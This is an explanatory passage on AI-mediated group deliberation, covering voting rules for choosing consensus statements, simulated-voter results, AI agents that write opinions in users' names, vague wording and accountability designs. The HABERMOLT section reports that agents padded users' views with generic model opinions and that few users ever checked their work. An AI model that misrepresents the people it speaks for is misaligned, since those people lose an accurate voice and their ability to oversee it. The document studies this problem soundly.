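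The guarantee depends on which drafts the model tends to write. If it wrote six versions of the midnight draft and one of each of the others, the three night owls would prefer 60% of the drafts to the 11 o'clock one. They could then block 11 o'clock and every earlier time, leaving only the midnight drafts. The Schulze method was chosen to keep duplicates from having this kind of effect.

Chooi and colleagues think each draft should count in proportion to how often the model writes it. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them almost as a single option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto standard, any subgroup with more than 1% of the voters could block the insult. The argument is strong when the model's mix of drafts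 is fair to everyone involved, but weighting drafts this way gives whoever trains or prompts the model a lot of power over the result.

Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on simulated voters. For each topic, GPT-5-mini played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements as each person would. Every rule saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The table shows the tolerance needed before nobody in the full population could block the chosen statement, in percentage points, so lower is better:

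| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Schulze method | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| Most first places | 8.65 | 1.42 |
| At random | 6.09 | 1.08 |
| New statement by a model that read the 20 statements | 0.55 | 1.68 |

The veto rule performs best, but it was designed to have the property this test measures. The Schulze method's average shortfall is also small, which suggests that cases like the music curfew were uncommon in these data. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, a model given only the topic wrote statements on abortion that needed a tolerance of about 28 points, compared with 0.13 for the veto rule. A mediator that relies on a model's general estimate of what is moderate could therefore badly misjudge a particular group.

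Real voters may also be harder to satisfy than simulated ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares groups of AI agents with the human groups they stand in for and reports more consensus among the agents.

### AI representatives

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write opinions and critiques. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes adds one. The Schulze method determines the winning statement, and the user can correct anything the agent has done.

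By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity score 0.745) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747).

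This suggests that the agents partly filled gaps in their notes with what a language model would typically say. The evidence about fidelity is indirect, because people who really agree should also have similar opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users interviewed may have had stronger or more unusual views. Researchers could test fidelity directly by asking users for their own opinions and rankings, then checking whether the group's result changes when these replace the agents' versions.

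Users rarely caught mistakes. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one, even though the site emailed them weekly to ask them to review their agent's riskiest action. Many of the other 83 probably never looked, though they may have been satisfied. Users' corrections usually updated the agent's notes but not the opinions it had already submitted to similar discussions. For now, a result from such a system is better evidence of what the agents would accept than of what their users would accept.

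### Vague wording and unsettled costs

A statement with little content can easily win everyone's endorsement. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that can have high support but low quality. The Habermas Machine's designers found its statements informative in groups of five, but warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland ones.

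They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for all ten clusters together. People could inspect the statements at every level. But layers can distort the result if each layer follows its majority. A position with six supporters at each of six tables, in each of six clusters, would win overall with only 216 supporters out of 1,000.

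Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement and concluded that there is a trade-off between being representative and being specific. Their evidence is mixed. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer a statement to a simple baseline. Both judges rated the statement from a model told to be specific as the most concrete, but one judged that only 26% of users would prefer it to the baseline, and the other 87%. The second judge gave the site's own method 93%, so by that measure the specific statement was only slightly less representative.

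Vagueness matters most when somebody has to pay. Suppose all five tenants endorse the statement "Everyone deserves quiet at night, and we should share the cost of soundproofing fairly," and the work costs $6,000. Four of them may think it fair for the drummer to pay all of it, while the drummer thinks it fair for each tenant to pay $1,200. Despite endorsing the same statement, they still disagree about who should pay $4,800.

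The designers reply that the machine's statements are proposals for people to discuss, and that a negotiation or a vote can follow. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) similarly compares such statements to a compass, which helps a group find its direction but shouldn't bind it to a route. This is a fair answer as long as everyone treats the statements as proposals, but a landlord who wanted to bill the drummer could still cite a unanimous endorsement. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) warns that premature consensus can silence disagreement and weaken a decision's legitimacy, and it looks for ways to help the losing side accept the outcome.

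A mediator can make this kind of misuse harder. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that every draft include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. The system would also link each clause to the people whose contributions shaped it, partly by rewriting the clause without a given contribution to see what changes. Anyone could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and nothing would be final until people ratified it. Nobody has yet tested the whole design, but naming the unresolved conflicts needs no new technology. The tenants' statement could end with "We have not agreed who pays", and the mediator would then have to help them divide the $6,000.
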